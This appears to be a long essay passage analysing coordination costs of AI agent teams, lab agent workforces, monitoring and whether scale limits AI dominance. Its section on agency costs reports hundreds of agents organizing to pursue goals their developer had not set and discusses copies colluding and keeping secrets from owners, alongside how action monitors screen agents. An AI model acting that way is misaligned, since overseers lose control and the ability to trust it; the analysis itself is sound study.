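A turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues let the single agent reason for longer to make up for working alone, so that every arrangement had the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. On average, the teams that exchanged messages did about as well as the single agent but took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns. These averages hide large differences between tasks:

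| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

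Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another looks for news about regulation and a third studies its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials into place and makes the item. A centralized team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the inventory and make the item, though only the last job needed its own agent.

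The fixed token budget explains part of the loss on PlanCraft, because tokens used for messages were not available for reasoning. A rich developer could give the team a larger budget. Commercial teams already use many tokens, and Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its research agents used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

The number of turns grew faster than the team did. For a team of $n$ agents, Kim and colleagues fitted

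$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. On this formula, doubling a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3. However, the fit uses averages for teams of at most four agents, and three agents took anywhere from 11 to 26 turns depending on how they worked. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven. Teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size when they worked by debate.

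Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams only 4.4-fold, because an orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The difference in wrong answers is far smaller. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

### How much the predictive model leaves unexplained

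Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict how well a given arrangement of agents would perform. It explains 37% of the variation in success on configurations left out of the fit. This rises to 41% if they measure an AI model's ability by its own results as a single agent instead of by a general index. The first version of the study explained 51% of the variation, so adding two benchmarks made the fit noticeably worse.

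Most of what the statistical model explains has little to do with coordination. A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. All the measurements of messages, overhead and errors add about one percentage point.

The predictive model is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and Kim and colleagues report that it picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer AI models it chose the hybrid team, and each time a centralized or decentralized team did better.

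Their main conclusion is that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room for improvement. This rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the two benchmarks they added later. They call it their most robust finding, but the statistical support seems weaker than that. The coefficient that passes both of their stricter checks shows only that teams tend to do well where a single agent does well. The coefficient for this ceiling effect has a p-value of 0.105 once they account for having only six benchmarks.

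If the ceiling is real, developers with better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, which would lower their coordination costs. Teams would still be useful, because developers can always move on to harder tasks that their best agents usually fail.

### Why teams fail

Success rates don't show what went wrong inside a team. Mert Cemri and colleagues studied this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by reading records of what each agent did and wrote, called traces. In their early work, human experts examined 150 tasks on five popular frameworks for building agent teams, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labeled them.

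Cemri and colleagues found 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share in an earlier set of just over 200 traces. The examples below come from *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026).

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its task or role; nothing tells the team when to stop | 41.8% |
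| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores what another has told it; the conversation drifts off the task | 36.9% |
| Verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | 21.3% |

Only the middle group, a little over a third of the failures, is plainly about coordination, because a single agent can also misread its task or skip a check. The shares describe only the failures, so they can't show how often a team fails where one agent would have succeeded.

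Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even an organization of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this as a reason to redesign the system rather than the agents. But Cemri and colleagues had also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, which were not enough either.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its list of failures with Cemri and colleagues' and finds some that arise only when agents serve separate people or hold private information. Copies of an AI that all work for one owner would avoid the failures that come from serving separate people, but each copy might still know things the others don't.

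### Two agents on the same code

Programming is a good test of coordination because a computer can check whether two agents' work fits together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task asks for two features that are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. In one condition, a single agent builds both features. In the other, two agents on separate machines build one feature each. They can message each other at any time, and their changes are merged at the end.

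Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Messaging took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps and reduced conflicting edits, but it did not significantly increase success. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so their changes merged cleanly and then failed.

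Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner were not carrying it out. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. The broken promises seem to come from unreliability rather than from conflicting goals, as agency costs would.

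On 46 of the tasks, they also tried larger teams. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was to be expected if each extra agent brought another feature to get right. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, the result for two agents would imply

$$\sqrt{0.686}\approx0.83,\qquad 0.83^3\approx57\%,\qquad 0.83^4\approx47\%$$

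The actual figures are well below these, so the larger teams seem to have lost something extra to coordination. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams, by contrast, usually gain from new members, but they did not give human teams the same tasks. Brooks's law describes the opposite effect, in which teams of human programmers do worse when members are added.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder cases. In its scenario, two developers each give an agent a request without knowing about the other. Some requests clash. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and the other wants the option of reverse order, and both changes rewrite the same line. Others only have to fit together, as when one agent writes a function that the other agent's code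 will use.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of the clashing tasks when one agent had both requests. Two agents working at the same time without knowing about each other solved 16%. Giving each agent the tests for its own half raised this only to 38%, while a single agent with all the tests solved 98%. In 58% of the teams' failures on clashing tasks, each half worked separately but no way of merging them worked.

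The agents mostly wrote to each other about the right things. On clashing tasks, 59% of pairs reached a concrete agreement about names or who would edit what. But they left about a third of their messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before they began to edit. Extra information could also do harm. When agents worked one after the other, showing the second the history of the first one's edits doubled the rate at which it overwrote them, from 15% to 30%. It apparently mistook some of those edits for failed attempts at its own task.

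Pairs did much better, at 56%, when each agent also received its partner's request. Most of these pairs put one agent in charge of the disputed code, and sometimes that agent did both jobs while the other withdrew. Putting one agent in charge works for a pair, but in a large organization it would recreate Kaldor's single coordinator.

### What each solved task costs

Mediratta and colleagues also published how many tokens each arrangement used, relative to a single agent. They weighted tokens roughly by price, so a token that the model writes counts five times as much as one it reads for the first time. Suppose a single agent attempts 100 clashing tasks and spends one unit on each. It spends 100 units and solves 62 tasks. A pair that exchanges messages at set points spends 163 units and solves 22. The costs per solved task are

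$$\frac{100}{62}\approx1.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{163}{22}\approx7.4$$

so the pair costs about 4.6 times as much. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

| Arrangement (Claude Opus 4.8) | Clashing tasks solved | Cost per solved task | Tasks that must fit together solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.6 | 86% | 1.2 |
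| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 2.2 | 77% | 1.5 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 7.3 | 57% | 2.0 |
| Two at once, with messages at set points | 22% | 7.4 | 71% | 2.0 |

Messages helped the pairs solve more tasks but used so many tokens that the number of tokens per solved task hardly changed. Failed attempts account for most of the extra tokens per solved task on clashing tasks, since even the unaware pairs used only 17% more tokens than a single agent. In Kim and colleagues' tests, which were not designed to produce conflicts, a single agent solved about three times as many tasks per token as a centralized team and five times as many as a hybrid one.

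Working in turn added fairly little overhead, but it gives up the speed that is usually the reason for having a team. With 100 agents, the last would have to wait for 99 others. Mediratta and colleagues also measured this overhead on tasks they chose because the requests interfere, so the results don't show how often that happens in ordinary work.

### Many agents on one program

Developers have nevertheless reported that dozens or even hundreds of agents built large programs together. The best documented case is the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun and now works at Anthropic, reported in July 2026 that Claude agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. The port used about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out work to many agents and collect the results.

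The rewriting itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner told the agents not to run slow commands and divided the work into four parts, each with its own copy of the files and 16 agents. One agent working at the same speed would have needed $64\times2=128$ days. Nothing compiled at first, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors, one package at a time.

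The old program made this work easy to divide because it was in effect a complete specification. An agent translating one file could learn from the Zig code how that file had to work with the others, without asking the agents translating them. The CooperBench agents had no such reference, because the code their work had to fit with did not exist yet.

Several layers of checking caught mistakes. Each set of changes went through two adversarial reviews, in which the reviewer looked for faults. Bun also had a test suite with a million assertions that did not depend on the programming language, so the same tests could compare the new program's behavior with the old one's. By his own account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems and changing the workflows to fix them.

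Anthropic has an interest in the port appearing successful, but there is some outside evidence that it worked. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the new version of Bun is in everyday use. Anthropic also says in its guide to such projects that individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages within a month. Nobody seems to have had a single agent do the same port for comparison, so we don't know how many tokens the agents wasted on duplicated work or bad merges.

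Amdahl's law also applies here. Even if unlimited agents had done the two days of rewriting instantly, the port would still have taken about nine days, unless more agents could also have shortened the testing and repairs.

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported that hundreds of agents had written a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. When Cursor first let the agents coordinate as equals through a shared file, 20 of them got about as much done as two or three would have. It got much better results when it had some agents plan the work and others carry it out. Outside programmers at first had trouble getting the published code to compile, so the number of lines is weak evidence of its quality.

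Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a similar problem in February 2026. He had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer. The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. When the remaining job was to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler compile most of the files, so each agent could look for bugs in different files.

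In all three projects, extra agents were of little use until someone found a way to divide the work. This fits Klein and Wieczorek's formula, in which the effort needed to check a job rises steeply with the share of its parts that must agree with each other.

### Whether better models lose less

The controlled tests used very small teams compared with an AI project that runs thousands of copies, and most of the models had no special training in cooperation. The tests are still good evidence against the idea that shared goals remove nearly all coordination costs. Agents with the same goal, often running the same model, performed much worse when their work overlapped. These results fit Shah's view of communication costs much better than Dai's.

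However, an owner can avoid much of this loss by giving a task with closely connected parts to one agent and using the other copies for separate work.

Newer models give mixed evidence on whether the loss is shrinking. On web research, Kim and colleagues tested three models that came out after their main set:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
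| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

All three models did better in a team, and the one that did best alone gained least, as expected given the ceiling. But choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results biases the comparison in favor of teams.

Messages between agents working on shared code seem to have improved. Khatua and colleagues found many of them vague or wrong, while Mediratta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 usually discussed the right problem. The agents still failed to act on what they had agreed. The drop from 62% to 16% is larger than the one in CooperBench, but the tasks were also chosen to be harder to combine.

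Agents that performed better alone did not reliably perform better in pairs. Mediratta and colleagues tested the open-weight model GLM 5.3 Flash in two programs that let a model edit and run code. In Claude Code, it solved 71% of the clashing tasks alone and 16% in unaware pairs. In OpenAI's Codex, it solved 60% alone and 25% in pairs. The software around a model may therefore affect a team's performance as much as the model itself does. These tests did not include some more recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

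Both groups suggest training models to cooperate, but neither tried it. The Chinese developer Moonshot did something close to this with Kimi K2.5, a model released in January 2026. It used reinforcement learning to teach an orchestrator to split a task among as many as 100 other agents, and reported that the team could finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Even at that speed, 100 agents would do the work of fewer than five. Moonshot reported results mainly for broad searches, which divide easily, so they don't show whether training would help two agents that need to change the same line of code.

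## Thousands of AI agents inside the laboratories (2026)

The controlled tests used small teams, but the companies that make the models now run thousands of agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Nearly all the information about such workforces comes from the companies that run them. These companies have reasons to make the agents look productive, since they sell the same agents to customers, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Later figures might be easier to trust because Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

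### What the companies report

Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a six-step scale from Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest step, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the count on its own models' ratings of internal records such as Slack messages.

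OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports hours of work instead. By mid-August, the company's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. Hours don't measure results, though, and over the previous six months people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

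The agents do seem to have made OpenAI's human staff less dependent on one another for help, since a researcher who can ask an agent doesn't have to wait for a colleague to be free. Researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help. Several teams that held office hours to fix other people's experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them.

More recently, in the filing for its share offering, Anthropic put the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average, as Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that by October Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo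 de sus modelos* reports that METR credited about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers can't check much of this. The code and progress figures also have different starting dates, but a 45-fold increase in code seems to have come with roughly a doubling in the rate of progress.

### Where the work queues

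Part of the gap comes from agents waiting for people. In a study of its own staff that Anthropic published in October, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). A waiting agent costs much less than an idle employee, but a team that can't keep up with the agents it already has would gain little from more.

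Researchers outside the laboratories have measured a similar queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

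Because developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could measure how each developer's output changed after starting and subtract the change in the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. From this comparison, they estimated that AI caused a roughly 1.5-fold increase. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Other methods give smaller estimates of AI's effect, so its direction is more certain than its size.

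The company did not have enough reviewers for the extra code:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from the first human review to merging. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a faulty change can stay in a program for years before anyone notices, and He and colleagues had no data on defects or breakdowns.

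In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to the software's release. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of when they adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

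| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this as a weak link: later stages still need people, whose capacity has not grown much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At zero, extra AI output would be useless without matching human effort, while at a high value one could easily replace the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage and equal weights is

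$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $A$ is AI output, $H$ is human effort, $Y$ is the finished product, and all three start at 1. Doubling $A$ alone raises $Y$ by 21%. A tenfold rise gives 26%, and so would an unlimited one. If human effort also became five times as productive, a tenfold rise in $A$ would multiply $Y$ by about six.

Human review may not explain the whole pattern. A team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule however much it puts into each one. Customer demand also matters, because faster review would not help a developer whose programs nobody wants. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

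### Checking as a cost of size

The need for checking does not by itself create a diseconomy of scale. If twice as many agents do twice as much work, twice as many reviewers can check it at the same cost per unit. The cost per unit rises when competent reviewers become scarce, when they have to compare each piece of work with more of the others, or when one person at the top insists on understanding everything, because her time is limited however large the firm grows.

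Experienced reviewers start out as junior staff, so an industry that hires few juniors could eventually have fewer people able to check its agents. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, though Anthropic's study doesn't show that AI was the only cause.

If the laboratories achieved their ambitions, people would have much more AI work to check. Anthropic has described one possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of organizations of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each person would be responsible for the work of a thousand. If checking one person's daily output took only 1% of a day, each employee would have ten days of checking to do every day.

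Software already does most of the monitoring of Anthropic's agents. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

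With ten times as many agents, Anthropic could still send 50 cases a week to people if the software ranked the worst ones first. The rest of the cost would be in chips, which a company can buy more of. Automated checking could remove the limit set by human attention, but people would then depend on the software's selection of cases.

Checking works less well if the checker is a copy of the worker. Suppose agents make 100,000 changes, 1,000 of them faulty, and a checker with independent judgment misses a tenth of the faults. One such checker would leave 100 faults, and a second would leave ten. Now suppose half of the faults come from a blind spot that every copy shares. One copy would let through 550 faults, and a second would only reduce this to 505. Reviewers built on a different model, or tests that run the program, would avoid much of this problem. The port of Bun had such tests, but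 many other tasks in a company do not.

### Agency costs among copies

Dai's argument for enormous firms assumed that the copies would be loyal. In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of agents running on an OpenAI model had organized themselves the month before to pursue goals that OpenAI had not set. This fits the definition of an agency cost, whether or not one says that the agents wanted anything, because the owner lost time and control to agents pursuing other goals.

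It also shows that many agents can coordinate without a manager. A purpose that each agent can pursue separately requires much less agreement than two changes to the same line of code, so this is consistent with the tests in which two agents could not agree on how to edit the same code. Copies can evidently act together with little effort in some circumstances, but their owner does not necessarily benefit.

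A human employer has a protection here that depends on employees being different from one another. Suppose 300 people would have to join a scheme against their firm, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

$$0.99^{300}\approx5\%$$

If the 300 are copies that respond alike, the chance could be close to 99%. Bostrom expected loyal copies to keep their owner's secrets well, and for the same reason disloyal copies could keep secrets from their owner. Real copies fall somewhere between responding alike and acting independently, since their circumstances differ and some of the agents in July took no part.

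An owner of copies therefore still has to devote resources to monitoring them. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI. These figures don't directly measure agency cost, because safety work includes research on future models as well as monitoring of present ones. The blocked actions can't all be counted as disloyal either, because a monitor can also stop honest mistakes and harmless actions.

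If monitoring takes a constant share of computing, it makes an AI project more expensive at every size but doesn't put large projects at a disadvantage to small ones. It would become a diseconomy of scale if agents could do more harm together than separately, because the owner would then have to watch combinations of agents, which grow in number faster than the agents themselves. Anthropic says its monitoring looks for behavior that develops gradually across several agents, but 30,000 agents can form about 450 million different pairs.

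### One fault in every copy

Copies can also all fail at once, because they can share the same fault. Suppose an organization has 1,000 workers, each with a 1% chance in any year of developing a fault serious enough to stop their work. If the workers are people whose faults are independent, about ten will stop in a typical year. If they are copies with one common fault, all 1,000 will stop in about one year out of 100, and none will stop in the other years. The average loss is ten workers a year in both cases.

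The laboratories had to stop whole classes of work in the summer of 2026. After discovering the July incident, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it placed further restrictions on its new model Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

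OpenAI lifted its summer pause in stages. Some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed on hold, and the largest planned training run restarted on August 28. In late September, after another incident during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

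Having several models limits the damage. In the workloads OpenAI analyzed, computing use by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August 7 restrictions, but use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, so the total fell by about 2%. Much of OpenAI's hardware stayed busy, though presumably on work that its researchers had considered less valuable.

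Human organizations can also stop all at once when something they share is faulty. After the Apollo fire of January 1967, NASA flew no astronauts for about 20 months while its contractors rebuilt the command module. But NASA's engineers could work on the repair because the fault was in the spacecraft, not in them. If the model that does most of a laboratory's research is faulty, the owner has to repair it with people, older models, or copies of the faulty model, which it no longer trusts.

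A repair to a model's weights reaches every copy as soon as the owner installs it, whereas a firm that wants to correct a habit among 1,000 employees has to retrain them one by one. An owner can also keep a second model in reserve, but has to pay to train it and loses some of the economies of scale of using one model everywhere. Even then, two models from the same laboratory may share a fault if they learned from the same data or in the same training environments.

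## Whether a cost of size prevents dominance or only slows it (2019–2026)

Slow review, shared faults and monitoring make a large AI project less productive than you would expect from the number of its copies. But a wasteful project can overtake the rest of the world if it grows faster for long enough.

### The growth gap

Let a project produce a share $s$ of world output. If it grows at a yearly rate $g$ while everyone else grows at $r$, the ratio of its output to theirs starts at $s/(1-s)$ and rises by a factor of $(1+g)/(1+r)$ each year. The project reaches half of world output when this ratio reaches 1, which takes

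$$T=\frac{\ln\frac{1-s}{s}}{\ln\frac{1+g}{1+r}}$$

years. A project that starts at 5% and grows 60% a year while the rest grows 10% needs

$$\frac{\ln 19}{\ln(1.6/1.1)}=\frac{2.94}{0.375}\approx7.9\ \text{years}$$

The table shows what happens if a cost of size lowers the project's growth.

| Project's yearly growth (everyone else grows 10%) | Time to reach half from 5% | Time to reach half from 0.3%, about Amazon's share |
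|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.9 years | 15.5 years |
| 30% | 17.6 years | 34.8 years |
| 10% | Never | Never |

If Amazon and the world economy kept growing as they did in 2025, Amazon would need about 105 years.

Losing even a large fixed share of output to coordination matters much less than growing slowly. If coordination wasted a fifth of the first project's output every year but left its growth at 60%, the project would be delayed in reaching half by only seven months.

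A cost that keeps rising with size could prevent dominance. Suppose the project's growth starts at 60% and falls by a fixed number of percentage points each time its share doubles. If it falls by 10 points, the project still reaches half of world output in about 13 years. If it falls by 20 points, the project's growth drops to 10%, the same as everyone else's, by the time it has 28% of world output, and its share stops rising. The project falls short of half if the drop per doubling is more than about 15 points. A cost of size therefore prevents dominance only if it closes the growth gap before the project reaches half. Studies have found that large firms grow only slightly more slowly than small ones, but none of the firms studied had even 1% of world output.

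### What a thousand times as many researchers would add

An AI project would owe much of its growth to research, and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Economists usually describe this with a research exponent, $p$. If $N$ researchers make progress at a rate of

$$v=cN^p$$

where $c$ is a constant, then a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 16 times as fast when $p$ is 0.4 and about 126 times as fast when it is 0.7. This is a severe diseconomy of scale, because at 0.4 each researcher adds less than a fiftieth of what one would achieve alone. Still, the larger project is always faster as long as $p$ is above zero.

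There is little evidence for any particular value. In a comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one of its authors called an exponent of 0.4 about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and thought it came from studies of software engineering. If 0.4 held at every headcount, a thousand researchers would achieve no more than one of them working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a real laboratory. It is easier to believe for a smaller change, such as doubling an already large staff. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also allows that the penalty may get worse as headcount rises, in which case no single exponent would fit.

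Some figures that look like estimates of $p$ measure other things, such as the contribution of thinking to research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the exponent for this contribution at 0.7, because labor accounts for around 70% of American spending on research and development. Its model uses a second exponent to allow for duplication. If both exponents were 0.7, the exponent for researchers alone would be $0.7\times0.7=0.49$, and a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress about 30 times.

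Historical data can't easily separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Either would explain why a field needs more and more researchers to keep up the same pace.

The exponent could be higher or lower for AI copies than for people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) expects copies to be easier to coordinate in some ways, because they start with identical weights, can share code and experiment logs, and don't need years of training. They also won't leave to found competitors, as many laboratory staff have. But copies today tend to have the same biases, which could slow research, just as a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams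 more varied than human ones.

Trammell mainly objects to the formula itself, which implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He proposes that there is a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, and that this limit rises only as tools for dividing and combining their work improve.

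A ceiling of this kind would help smaller rivals more than a low exponent does. If the available tools can keep only 10,000 copies usefully busy, a leader with 100,000 would progress no faster than a rival with 10,000, at least until it found better tools and kept them secret. Nobody has measured the ceiling. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

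### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If clever planning can replace experiments, a project can make progress by running more copies on a fixed supply of chips. Otherwise, the extra copies will mostly wait for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor can substitute for compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated an elasticity of substitution from how much the laboratories' compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Demirer and colleagues estimated the same kind of elasticity for AI output and human effort. If the elasticity is above 1, more labor can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

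Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies easy substitution. In their second, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and the estimate was close to zero. The same history supports opposite conclusions because compute got cheaper while each near-frontier experiment got more expensive.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. A separate estimate is that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would change their result if the true ratio had changed over time, but not if it had stayed constant.

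AI could also make better use of scarce chips by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight research tasks. Each model or human expert proposed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less chip time than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). However, the tasks gave quick feedback, and a model won't necessarily save as much time on a large cluster as on one chip.

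Scarce compute is a weaker barrier to dominance than it appears, because it slows the leader's rivals too. If progress depends mostly on chips, the project with the most chips will move fastest. Its share would stop rising only if rivals could get enough chips to match it, or if extra chips stopped being useful.

### Whether a lead in research keeps growing

A project with more researchers may gain only a limited lead. Suppose a leader has ten times as many researchers as its rival, both staffs grow at the same rate, and research effort is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power $p$. Suppose also that each time a model's efficiency doubles, the same research effort produces half the percentage improvement per year. The leader's models end up about 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's if $p$ is 0.4, or five times if it is 0.7, and after that both improve at the same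 rate. The gap keeps widening only if better AI adds enough to the research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency. From the relation between training compute and scores, they infer that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least another 1%, so a full point must increase it by

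$$\frac{1\%}{0.065}\approx15\%$$

For the actual figure, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was near zero, so each point was worth

$$4^{1/16}-1\approx9\%$$

On these numbers the feedback loop is not yet strong enough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high. They also expect the value of each point to be rising, so the latest points may have been worth more than the 9% average.

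The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. Their result seems fair as a best guess, but it can't rule out that an acceleration has already begun.

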